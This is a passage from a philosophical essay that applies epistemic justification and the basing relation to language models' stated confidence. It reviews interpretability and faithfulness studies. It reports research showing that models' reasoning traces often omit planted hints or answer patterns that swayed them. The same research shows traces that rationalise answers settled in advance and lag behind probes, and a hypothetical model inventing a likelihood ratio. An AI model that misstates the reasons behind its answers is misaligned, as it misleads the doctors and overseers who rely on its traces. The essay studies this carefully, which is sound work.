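One reply denies the first premise and explains its appeal. Beddor mentions the suggestion that the victim's beliefs are unjustified but excusable, because he can't discover the deception from the inside. Feldman and Conee describe a case that is a problem for this reply. Hilary is a brain in a vat whose captors have given him a false memory of eating oatmeal yesterday. In one version, the memory is faint and he can't think why he would have eaten something he finds distasteful. In another, it is vivid and oatmeal is a typical breakfast for him. His belief seems much better justified in the second version, though in both it is false and has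 an artificial source. If a defender of the reply says that only the second belief is fully excusable, then excuses come in degrees that follow the evidence, and it is hard to see how they differ from what internalists call justification.

Another reply, which Goldman proposed in 1986, is to count a process as reliable if it yields mostly true beliefs in normal worlds, those that fit our general beliefs about what the world is like. The victim's processes are reliable by this standard, and so is trusting a vivid memory over a faint one. BonJour objects that this removes the point of reliabilism. Actual reliability is valuable because it makes a belief likely to be true, but a process that would be reliable in a normal world may produce only false beliefs in this one.

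Something similar could happen to a language model. Suppose two hospitals run the same model and give it identical prompts containing a lab report, but the report at one hospital is forged. The model performs the same computation and gives the same diagnosis with a confidence of 0.9. It seems odd to say that it handled the report well in one hospital and badly in the other, and internalists can explain why. Goldman's proposal would also give the two answers the same status, if reports are mostly genuine in a model's normal conditions. Whichever theory is right about the model, a doctor at the hospital with the forged report still risks a wrong diagnosis if she relies on the 0.9.

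### What a model could have access to

For people, access by reflection means roughly that someone could identify her reason by stopping to think, without doing any research. Alston (1988), in *An Internalist Externalism*, suggests that this matters because our concept of justification comes from the practice of challenging one another's beliefs and answering such challenges. A person answering a challenge can cite only what she is able to find out. "Access" could mean at least four things for a language model, and we can use this practice to test them.

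The narrowest definition of a model's accessible reasons includes only what it has written in its reasoning trace. These reasons are available to everything the model computes afterwards, although it may not actually rely on them. But a model may also answer from a document in its prompt without writing a trace, and could cite the document if challenged. Requiring a written reason would be like requiring people to have their reasons in mind at every moment. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry rejects that requirement as a general condition on knowledge, because most of what we know is stored in memory.

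We could instead count everything in the model's context, which is all the text it is processing, including the question, any documents and the trace so far. This fits a distinction that Feldman and Conee draw in reply to Goldman. A train passenger who has just woken up could learn about the landscape by opening his eyes, but until he does, he has no evidence about it. Likewise, a document that a search program could fetch isn't among the model's reasons until the program fetches it. If the context is a thousand pages long and the model misses one sentence that contradicts its answer, it is unclear whether the model has that evidence. Alston would probably say it does, because he requires only that a ground be the sort of thing a subject can typically notice.

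A third candidate is whatever the model could state if asked. This comes closest to the practice of answering challenges, and it covers facts stored in the weights as well as text in the context. But asking starts a new computation. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?* points out that a model can often support an immediate answer with a proof or experimental evidence that played no part in producing it. At best, the reply shows that the model had propositional justification. Sometimes it doesn't show even that, since working out a proof on request may give the model a new reason, as opening one's eyes can, rather than recall one it already had. A model can also make up a plausible reason, as Norman could if pressed.

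The broadest candidate for an accessible reason is any internal state that the model's later computation can use. When a language model processes a new token, it draws on activations it computed for earlier ones, and these may carry information that never appears in its output. Counting them as reasons would allow for cases like one of Alston's, in which someone recognises John Jones from facial features she couldn't specify. A mentalist might accept this, if such states are mental. An access internalist would object that it lets in too much, because Norman's later thinking can also use his hunch about the President, and being usable doesn't make a state a reason.

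The best definition is probably that a consideration is accessible to a model if it is in the context or the model can recall it, and if the model can state it and adjust its confidence when given grounds for doubting that consideration. This excludes activations the model can't report and reasons it thinks up only when challenged. Accessibility would still be a matter of degree, because a model may recall a fact under one wording of a question and not under another.

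The model may have access to reasons that its users never see. A company may show users only a summary of a trace, or leave out the documents that a search program fetched. People can also have access to reasons that the model lacks. A researcher with a probe can detect a state that the model is unable to report, and a developer can have the model's record on a thousand similar questions when the model has no access to it. An internalist judges the model's confidence only by the reasons accessible to the model. To judge whether a patient is justified in relying on the answer, an internalist will consider the reasons accessible to her, which exclude even a flawless argument if it is in a trace she can't open.

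### Forgotten evidence

In Goldman's example, Sally remembers that broccoli is healthy but not where she read it. If her original evidence is gone, it is unclear what accessible reason she has for her belief now. This is a problem for internalists because most human knowledge is like this.

Feldman and Conee give two answers. First, Sally's memory may be vivid and come with a feeling of confidence, which is a kind of evidence. Second, she has background knowledge, since she has heard that vegetables are good for people and knows that she is generally right about this sort of thing. If she had neither the background knowledge nor any reason to trust her memory, Feldman and Conee doubt that her belief would be justified.

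Goldman's second version of the story is harder to answer. This time Sally read that broccoli is healthy in an unreliable tabloid, and she has again forgotten the source. Her memory and background knowledge are the same as before, so internalists have to say that her belief is just as justified. But it was unjustified when she formed it, so it seems to have become justified because she forgot where it came from. Feldman and Conee accept this. In their view, Sally has lost a reason for doubt, and what remains supports the belief. They add that she doesn't know that broccoli is healthy, since her justified belief is true only by luck. To make their view more plausible, they imagine that she also believes peas are healthy, which she learned from a good newspaper. She has forgotten both sources, and the two memories seem equally trustworthy to her, so it would be unreasonable for her to give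 up one belief and keep the other.

A language model answering from training is nearly always in Sally's position, because it usually can't tell which text an answer came from. People are often in this position too, since most who can state Fermat's Last Theorem have never worked through the proof, but a model recalls far more facts than any person. Writing a trace doesn't remove the problem, because the facts it starts from often come from training too. So an internalist who insists on the original evidence, or on a specific reason for each claim, must say that most of a model's factual answers are unjustified, however accurate they are.

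A more lenient internalist could say that the model has the same kind of justification that Feldman and Conee attribute to Sally. If the model can tell that it recalls something strongly, and knows that what it recalls that strongly is right 90% of the time, it has an accessible reason for a confidence of 0.9. But this one reason supports the same confidence for thousands of unrelated answers. It also relies on a frequency, so it faces the reference class problem again. What the model strongly recalls about drugs may be right less often than what it strongly recalls about capitals.

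Fetching a document is a better remedy because it replaces the lost evidence with evidence about the claim itself. An internalist has a reason to fetch one even when the model's memory is already reliable, while a reliabilist thinks it is worthwhile only if it makes the answers more accurate.

### Reasons for a number

A reason to think something is true doesn't always justify a particular degree of confidence in it. Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a patient with an injured ankle has a fracture, and includes figures from her clinic in the prompt. Of the clinic's patients with such injuries, 30% have a fracture. Among those with a fracture, 80% can't put weight on the foot, compared with 20% of the others. This patient can't put weight on the foot. That finding is four times as common with a fracture as without one, so its likelihood ratio is 4.

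The model's trace converts the base rate into odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio and converts back:

- prior odds: 0.30 / 0.70 = 3/7
- new odds: 3/7 × 4 = 12/7
- confidence: 12 / (12 + 7) ≈ 0.63

We can check this by counting. Of 1,000 such patients, 300 have a fracture, and 240 of them can't put weight on the foot. Of the other 700, 140 can't either. So 240 of the 380 patients with this finding, or 63%, have a fracture. The trace contains both premises and the rule that connects them, so it comes close to what BonJour calls a complete reason. If the doctor doubts the answer, she can see which figure to question.

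Suppose another trace lists the patient's age, the swelling and the inability to put weight on the foot, and then gives 0.63 as the probability of a fracture. These are good reasons to suspect a fracture, but they justify at most a rough range and don't favour 0.63 over 0.5 or 0.8. An internalist might conclude that the number is unjustified. That may be too strict, because an experienced doctor can weigh many signs at once without being able to say how much each contributed, and Alston allows for beliefs that rest on more evidence than a person can list. But then the support for the exact number comes from something outside the trace, and the best way to check it is to look at how often such estimates are right.

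A third trace repeats the first trace's calculation, but the prompt contained no figures about putting weight on the foot, and the model made up the ratio of 4. The arithmetic is still correct. With a ratio of 2 the answer would have been 0.46, and with a ratio of 8 it would have been 0.77, so whether a fracture comes out as more likely than not depends on the invented number. To someone who sees only the trace, this confidence looks better supported than the confidence in the second trace, but its support may well be worse.

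The doctor can expose the invention by checking the prompt. An invented ratio is harder to detect when the model claims to remember it from a medical study. The figure may change when the model answers again, but a model can also repeat a false figure consistently. If a remembered ratio and an invented one leave the model in the same internal state, mentalism implies that the model's confidence in each is equally justified, as with Sally's beliefs about peas and broccoli. A reliabilist can distinguish the two cases, since ratios that come from real studies are presumably right more often.

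Even when the figures are sound, the model can combine them incorrectly. Suppose it also counts the swelling, which is twice as common with a fracture, and multiplies the odds by 2. The result, 0.77, is correct only if swelling and the inability to put weight on the foot are independent, both among patients with a fracture and among those without. People with badly injured ankles tend to have both, so the model probably counts some of the evidence twice. By BonJour's standard, the model needs a reason to assume independence, and traces seldom include one.

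### Where the reasons stop

The doctor could also ask why the model started from 30%. If it cited the clinic's records, she could ask for a reason to trust them. Every answer is another claim that seems to need a reason of its own. This is the regress of reasons, and an internalist must say where it ends.

BonJour once held that beliefs justify one another by fitting together, but he now thinks this fails because someone could invent a consistent system of beliefs that had no contact with reality. A trace full of made-up figures that agree with one another would be a small example. He instead stops the regress of justification at conscious experience. If you see a green triangle, your awareness of it is part of the experience and needs no justification. You can compare the belief "I am seeing a green triangle" directly with what you see.

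A language model probably has nothing equivalent. The nearest thing may be the text in its context, since the model can check the claim that the recorded rate is 30% against the records themselves. That check supports only a claim about the text. To reach a conclusion about ankles, the model also has to assume that clinics usually record fractures accurately. Beddor observes that Bayesians face the same difficulty with priors that the rest of us face with scepticism, because in both cases the evidence supports a conclusion only given background assumptions. One proposal is to start by treating all the possibilities as equally likely, but then the prior depends on how we divide them up, as Alfred's chance of not having paid did. A reliabilist can say that the assumption about clinics is justified if a reliable process produced it, without requiring further reasons for it.

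Anyone who requires believers to be justified in thinking that their reasons are good enough faces a separate regress. That further belief would need its own reason, which the believer would also have to be justified in thinking good enough, and so on. Alston rejects the requirement because nobody has infinitely many beliefs, and Feldman and Conee agree that having the right evidence is enough. BonJour's demand for a complete reason is less extreme, but few can meet it. He says that his German shepherd, Emma, seemed to know when there was a squirrel across the quad, but concedes that she probably had no reasons in his sense and that this is a real difficulty for his view.

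Alston's own position combines internalism and reliabilism. To be justified, a belief must have the kind of ground that the believer can fairly easily identify on reflection. The ground must also reliably indicate that the belief is true, but the believer doesn't need to know or even suspect that it does. So a child who notices that her kitten isn't running around as usual can be justified in believing that it is sick. Norman isn't justified, because beliefs that seem to come from nowhere have no accessible ground. The demon's victim isn't justified either, since his experiences don't indicate the truth, so Alston's theory answers only one of the two objections.

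He adds that a good ground justifies a belief only provisionally. If the believer knows, or is justified in believing, something that counts strongly against the belief or undermines its support, the belief is no longer justified. Suppose the model's 0.63 is based on the clinic's figures, and the prompt also contains a notice withdrawing them because of a recording error. The notice was sent by mistake and the figures are accurate, but a model with good reason to believe the notice is no longer justified in relying on them.

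Zhao (2022), in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, argues that the believer's perspective can also strengthen justification. Zhao objects that Tang's theory, which applies Alston's idea of an adequate ground to credences, doesn't properly explain how one credence can be more justified than another. Suppose two models have a confidence of 0.63 based on the same accurate figures, and one of them has also read an audit which found that the clinic records fractures correctly. The audit gives that model no reason to change its confidence, but on Zhao's view it can make that confidence better justified.

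## Whether the reasons in the trace are the reasons relied on

A model could have that audit in its context, cite it in its trace, and still base its confidence on something else. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, gives a human example. Two jurors hear the same strong evidence that a defendant is innocent. One believes the defendant is innocent because of the evidence. The other stays undecided until he reads in his horoscope that he should see the best in people today, and then he believes it too. Both have good reasons for the belief, so both have propositional justification, but only the juror who relied on the evidence has doxastic justification. If the superstitious juror later defended his vote by going through the evidence, he would give a good argument for the verdict but misrepresent why he believed it.

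A reasoning trace may be a defence of this kind. A good argument in the trace gives the model at most propositional justification for its confidence, unless the confidence is based on that argument.

### Believing for a reason

Most philosophers who write about the basing relation think that a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes the belief in the right way. Blake-Turner's *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons* sets out the main argument for this causal view. Someone may have several good reasons to take an umbrella: it is raining, the umbrella suits her outfit, and it makes a decent walking stick. If she takes it only for the sake of her outfit, it is hard to say what makes that her reason except that it caused her to take the umbrella.

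The words "in the right way" are meant to exclude deviant causal chains. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia is a cause of his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for believing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a repair by Kevin McCain, who counts only direct causes. This excludes the belief about Sylvia, which affects the belief about his leg only through the spilled tea and the pain. But it also implies that if Sally infers one claim from her evidence and a further claim from the first, her belief in the further claim isn't based on the evidence. Moore prefers to require that a reason cause the belief by virtue of supporting it. The belief about Sylvia doesn't meet this condition because it causes the belief about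 his leg by startling him.

On the dispositional account, whether a belief is based on a reason depends on how the believer would respond if things changed. Someone who treats a consideration as her reason will cite it when asked, and will tend to give up the belief if she learns that the consideration is false or irrelevant. The juror who relied on the evidence would reconsider if a key witness turned out to have lied, and the superstitious juror would reconsider if he found that he had read the wrong star sign. Blake-Turner points out that a response can fit a disposition without coming from it. Ernest Sosa imagines a fragile vase that shatters when it hits the floor, but only because a demon zaps it at that instant. To exclude such cases, we again seem to need the idea of causing in the right way.

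On the doxastic account, a belief is based on a reason if the believer thinks the reason is a good one for holding it. Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer supports this view. Everyone thinks the lawyer's client committed eight murders. The lawyer believes him innocent of the eighth because of a card reading, and then finds a complicated argument that proves it. He recognises that the argument is good, but he wants the case closed so badly that only his faith in the cards lets him believe in his client's innocence. Lehrer thinks the argument gives the lawyer knowledge even though it doesn't cause his belief. Goldman disagrees, and he seems to be right, since the lawyer would still believe his client innocent if the argument turned out to be flawed. The doxastic account also implies that if a cult member accepts his leader's claim that God's existence is a good reason for everything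 the member believes, then he bases all his beliefs on God's existence.

For language models, the doxastic account would make basing far too easy. A trace often contains sentences like "this finding supports a fracture", and the whole problem is whether the finding did any work. The causal and dispositional accounts are more useful because they can be tested, by changing a reason and seeing what happens to the answer. (Moore argues that only mental states can stand in the basing relation. If models have none, we can still ask the functional question of whether a model's confidence depends on a consideration as a person's belief depends on her reason.)

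### Influences that the trace leaves out

In the best-known experiments, researchers plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on the question they had to answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The traces contained arguments for the chosen answers but never mentioned the pattern.

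In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left the hint out also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is no sign that the model has listed all its reasons.

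In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights, in 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The measured rate also varied with the classification method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A simple keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who can't open the trace is much less likely to learn about the hint.

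*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful traces on standard benchmarks, even when the prompts are unmodified and contain no planted hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and defends it with a different line of reasoning each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

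These results show that answers often depend partly on something missing from the trace. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out isn't the same as giving a false account, because any short text must omit most of the network's computation. If a trace omits a hint merely for brevity, other traces for the same question should sometimes include it. They sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance was close to 0.9 for the small model gemma-3-4b-it, but below 0.5 for two small Llama models. When the hint was in the metadata, or was a black square beside the suggested option, extra samples made little difference for any of the three models. So brevity may explain some omissions, but probably not most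 of them. Even when it does, users can still miss the hint, because they usually read only one trace.

Zaman and Srivastava's other experiment is more revealing. They measured the probability that a model gave to the hinted answer under three conditions:

- the original question with the original trace
- the question with the hint added, but still with the original trace
- the original question, but with a trace the model had written after seeing the hint

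The hint's direct effect is the rise from the original condition to the one with only the hint added. The effect through the trace is the rise from the original condition to the one with only the trace swapped. With the professor's hint, the effect through the trace was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces never mentioned the professor. The arguments in those traces therefore helped to produce the answer, but the model wrote those particular arguments because of the hint. Similarly, a juror might look for evidence of innocence because of his horoscope and then be persuaded by what he finds. His evidence is real, but he would have selected it whether or not the defendant was innocent.

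An omission also doesn't settle whether the model's confidence is justified. A professor's opinion is evidence, so a model that relies on it may be justified in being fairly confident, even if its trace gives a different reason. Conversely, if the superstitious juror cited his horoscope, his account would be faithful but his belief would still be unjustified.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

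One way to test whether the reasons in a trace matter is to change the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue the trace from there, and asked for its answer. The scores below are roughly the share of edits that changed the answer, averaged over positions in the trace.

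| Questions | Cutting | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers often depended on the trace for the algebra problems, but for the school science questions they were nearly always the same regardless of changes to the trace. The LogiQA results show that a trace can influence answers without improving them. In further tests, larger models tended to rely less on their traces, probably because they could answer more of the questions without them.

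One of the algebra problems gives a detailed example of reliance. In an imaginary population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The original trace multiplied these figures and gave the correct answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%. The answer moved down, as it should have, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

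### When the answer settles

More recent experiments try to predict a model's final answer at each point in its trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used a probe on the model's activations, cut the trace and forced the model to answer, and showed the text so far to another language model as a monitor.

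On MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the monitor could. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave over 90% to R1's eventual answer before the trace began. The trace still opened with the need to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three predictions started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the monitor's and the probe's accuracy rose. For R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its traces lagged behind its answers even on hard questions.

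Expressions of doubt were at least partly genuine. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as common per step in these traces as in the rest. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether doubt came before or after shifts in the probe's confidence.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the forced answers are stronger evidence than the probe results that the model had settled early. But settling early doesn't make the confidence unjustified. R1 may have remembered what "New World Order" meant, as Sally remembers that broccoli is healthy. Its answer would then rest on memory, and its review of the options would at most be an additional reason.

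Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked only at traces that made a difference, where the model got the question wrong without one. They studied three smaller models on mathematics, logic and science questions, cutting each trace after every sentence and recording how confidently the model then answered. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The jump came after 13–23% of the trace in gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. Later sentences, including many that appeared to question or recheck the answer, barely changed the answer's probability.

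Scalena and colleagues then corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics by adding or subtracting up to 5. When they kept only the part of the trace up to the jump and corrupted 20% of its numbers, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and corrupted 20% of the numbers after the jump, it kept its answer in 95%. Some of this gap comes from the design, because the model still had the intact earlier part to rely on in the second test but had only the corrupted part in the first.

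When Scalena and colleagues corrupted half of the later numbers, the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs. They call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect, but this result suggests that it could have had one. Suppose an accountant adds up a column twice to check her total. If the sums agree, her answer is the same as it would have been without the second sum, but she would have changed it if they had disagreed. To distinguish her from someone who only pretends to check, we have to make the check fail, because removing a successful check leaves the answer unchanged in both cases.

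### What a surviving or changed answer shows

The accountant's case is one of several in which an answer survives the loss of a reason it was based on. Philosophers compare such cases to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. If the middle leg could hold the table up alone, and so could the other four together, the table will stay up when the middle leg is removed, even though that leg was bearing weight. Similarly, a person can base a belief on two reasons that are each sufficient for it.

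Barez and colleagues argue that language models often have redundant routes to the same answer. A model may get the square root of 144 by recalling that 12 × 12 = 144, by calculating, and by matching the question to similar ones from training. If the model still answers 12 after someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from its trace, Barez and colleagues conclude that it wasn't relying on that step. This doesn't follow, because the model may have relied on both the step and its memory. It may even have relied on the step alone and turned to memory only because the step was deleted. Researchers have found that when they block one route through a network, another can take over.

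Removing reasons in combination would help, as it does with redundant words in a prompt, but it is just as laborious. Another remedy is to look at the confidence instead of the answer. For the patient with the injured ankle, the clinic's figures supported a 63% chance of a fracture. Suppose the prompt also reports tenderness over the bone, which is three times as common among patients with a fracture as among those without one. Suppose also that the two signs are independent within each group.

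| Signs reported | Confidence supported | Fracture more likely than not? |
|---|---|---|
| Can't put weight on foot, and tenderness | 0.84 | Yes |
| Tenderness only | 0.56 | Yes |
| Can't put weight on foot only | 0.63 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.30 | No |

Removing either sign leaves the answer at "yes", so testing only the answer would make it seem that neither sign mattered. But the confidence should fall noticeably in both cases, so redundancy is a smaller problem for a test of confidence. It is still a problem when two sentences repeat the same finding, because removing one of them should change nothing. It is also a problem when each of two proofs is conclusive, because the confidence stays near 1 when either is removed.

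When editing the trace does change the answer, the causal link may be deviant. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited trace can be unlike anything the model met in training, so the model may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the step's content. A model's confidence might also drop because the trace is shorter, or because the edit removed the word "clearly". The missing step would then have caused the change much as Sylvia caused the belief about the leg. Lanham and colleagues ruled out some such possibilities for their model. Replacing the trace with dots didn't improve accuracy over having no trace, so the trace didn't help merely by adding computing time. Rewording the trace made little difference, so the model wasn't relying on its exact phrasing.

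*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) relays a more general objection, that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside. Intervening inside the network can help. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is good evidence because the explanation predicted that particular answer, which a merely disruptive edit would be unlikely to produce. But the method takes a lot of work for each prompt, and the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the original.

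Where the researcher makes the change also matters. If she deletes the patient's inability to put weight on the foot from the trace but leaves it in the prompt, the model can still use it. If the model's confidence then doesn't change, that shows only that the confidence didn't depend on the written step. The model might still be relying on the finding in the prompt.

### Whether models lack basing altogether

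Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack a proper basing relation. The argument draws on two experiments in which a model repeatedly diagnosed a problem, explained what it expected a change to do, and made the change. In one, the model tried to speed up programs by adjusting how a compiler translated them into machine code. Its changes improved the result 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In the other, it adjusted the settings used to train a neural network. Its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, but only 60% of the changes helped.

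Chacón Sartori infers that the model's actions don't depend on its explanations. The figures don't support this, because they measure whether the explanations were true and whether the actions worked, not whether the actions depended on the explanations. In one case, the model recommended a change to reduce cache misses (failures to find data in fast memory). The program ran slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. The model may still have recommended the change because it expected fewer cache misses. Similarly, the superstitious juror's true belief is certainly based on the horoscope, even though the horoscope is a bad reason for it.

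In the other experiment, the model correctly found that a new training method had made training unstable, but the remedy it chose failed. A remedy can fail even when it was chosen because of a correct diagnosis, as sometimes happens in medicine. We would expect the same two sets of figures whether the model's actions always followed from its explanations or never did. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to change the diagnosis and see whether the model chose a different remedy.

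The experiments on traces do make such changes, with mixed results. Lanham and colleagues' model depended heavily on its traces for algebra and hardly at all for school science. So it is more plausible that basing varies with the model and the question than that it is always absent. Chacón Sartori's figures do support a different conclusion, that a coherent explanation is a poor guide to whether the action will work.

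### Testing the confidence

A faithfulness evaluation meant to show whether a confidence is justified should test the confidence as well as the answer. The natural test is to remove or weaken one reason and check whether the confidence moves in the right direction and by about the right amount. In the ankle example, removing the patient's inability to put weight on the foot from the prompt should lower the confidence from 0.84 to 0.56. If the sign were described as only twice as common with a fracture as without one, instead of four times, the confidence should fall to 0.72. If the patient could put weight on the foot, it should fall to 0.24.

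The shift is easiest to judge in odds. Going from 0.84 to 0.56 divides the odds of a fracture by 4, which is the likelihood ratio of the missing sign. If the model's confidence fell only to 0.70, the odds would fall by a factor of about 2.2. On a logarithmic scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, the model would have given the sign a little over half the weight it should have, though a test of the answer alone would show no change.

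A researcher running this test would need questions for which the right shift is known, such as questions whose prompts give all the relevant frequencies. She would have to remove the reason from both the prompt and the trace, then let the model rewrite the rest of the trace, since the old one might end with "84%" for the model to copy. She would need many runs of each version because stated probabilities vary widely between traces. As a control, she should separately remove an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If that lowered the confidence just as much, the link would probably be deviant. She should record both the stated and the internal confidence, because a reason might affect only one of them.

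Varying a reason in several ways also makes deviant links less likely. A model that reacts to the length of its trace might lower its confidence when a sign disappears, but it wouldn't also lower it by the right amount when a 4 becomes a 2. Someone thinking of Sosa's vase could still wonder whether the pattern comes from the right disposition. But a model that kept passing these tests on new questions would have the dispositions we look for in a person who believes for a reason.

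Existing experiments contain parts of this test. Scalena and colleagues tracked the probability of an answer sentence by sentence, and Lanham and colleagues changed specific figures and observed the effect on the answer. Zaman and Srivastava came closest by measuring how far a different trace shifted the probability of an answer. None of the three compared the shift with the shift the reasons justified, and none tested a model's stated confidence.

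Reliabilists need the results as much as internalists do, because they can't apply Pettigrew's condition without knowing the ground of a confidence, which the test helps to identify. But passing the test wouldn't show that the reasons are good. A model that made up the likelihood ratio of 4 could pass perfectly, because its confidence would still change as the researcher changed that figure.

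## What a model's stated confidence depends on

The test at the end of the previous section starts with a reason and checks whether a model's confidence follows it. Researchers have also started with the stated number and looked for what produces it inside the network. A model might write "90%" only because people who answer questions in its training text usually sound sure. It might also derive the number from its token probabilities or from an evaluation of its answer.

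### Where the number is formed

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether Gemma 3 27B works out its confidence when asked for it or has already done so by the end of its answer. They showed the model a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing any reasoning.

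The activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the prompt, a line break separates the answer from the request for a rating, so the request can't affect the activations at the line break. If these activations already encode a level of confidence in the answer, the model formed it before the request.

The first method was steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the activations. The researchers used the difference between the average activations in confident and unconfident cases as the pattern. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62 at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon just before the rating. It had no effect at the token right after the line break.

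The second method, patching, disrupts the model's computation and then restores one part of it. Kumaran and colleagues took questions on which the model was confident and replaced the activations for the answer with averages from other questions. The confidence rating fell to the lowest label. When they restored the original activations only at the line break in a single layer, part of the confidence returned.

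Both results could also occur if the line break merely stored the answer. To check this, the researchers took the line-break activations from a question the model answered with low confidence and put them into the run for one it answered with high confidence. The confidence rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had less effect, so the changes weren't just the result of disrupting the run.

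Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked particular tokens from attending to others. With a shorter prompt, stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping it from attending to the line break changed about 21%. They conclude that the model gathers its confidence from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it for the rating. With the longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information can also travel through the hundred or so tokens in between.

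The line break played the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small, except that disrupting the line break alone didn't disturb Magistral's rating, because tokens in its reasoning trace also carried the confidence. It is still uncertain whether the assessment is automatic, because the prompt opened by introducing an answer that the model had given before, which may have led it to start evaluating.

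The stored assessment is also more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Despite this extra information, the ratings were slightly worse than the average token probability at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

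### Whether models act on it

A model's stated confidence could draw on a lot of information without affecting anything else the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by letting models decline to answer. They gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them. Its token probabilities from the first round predicted which questions it declined, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty.

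They then steered Gemma 3 27B while it made these choices. It declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The effect is large, but it is less direct evidence than it seems, because the steering pattern came from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining. The pattern may therefore partly represent an inclination to decline. The researchers attribute two thirds of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to the real answers. Since the model picks the most probable option, such a shift is almost the same as declining less often.

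In all four models, a confidence rating given in a separate run helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities and difficulty. The ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. So stated confidence reflects something that also bears on the model's choices and is partly independent of token probabilities.

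### Information that doesn't reach the number

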